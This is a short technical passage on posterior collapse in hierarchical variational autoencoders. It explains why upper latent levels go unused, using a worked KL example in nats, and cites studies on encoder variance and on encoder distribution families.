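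Upper levels often go unused. *Missing Data Imputation and Acquisition with Deep Hierarchical Models* (2022) explains that if the decoder is powerful enough, the model tends to use only the latent variables closest to the data. This follows from the objective. Suppose that z₁ carries 10 nats of information about the image, and that its distribution over all images differs from a standard normal by 1 nat. If z₂ is idle and the prior for z₁ is standard normal, the KL terms total 11 nats. A perfect upper level could provide a better prior and reduce this to 10 nats, but no further. That gain of 1 nat is small compared with the 10 nats z₁ carries, and there is no gain if z₁ already matches its prior.

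*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves that in a two-level linear model, letting training adjust the encoder's variance contributes to collapse. Its experiments suggest that the result also helps predict collapse in nonlinear models. Several newer designs share part of the network between the encoder and the decoder, which helps keep each level's distribution close to the prior from the level above.

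A level that appears collapsed may still have had information to represent. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) notes that a poorly chosen family of distributions for the encoder can let the encoder's distribution collapse even when the true distribution of the latent values given the input has not. Before interpreting any level, one should therefore check its KL and whether resampling it changes the output.
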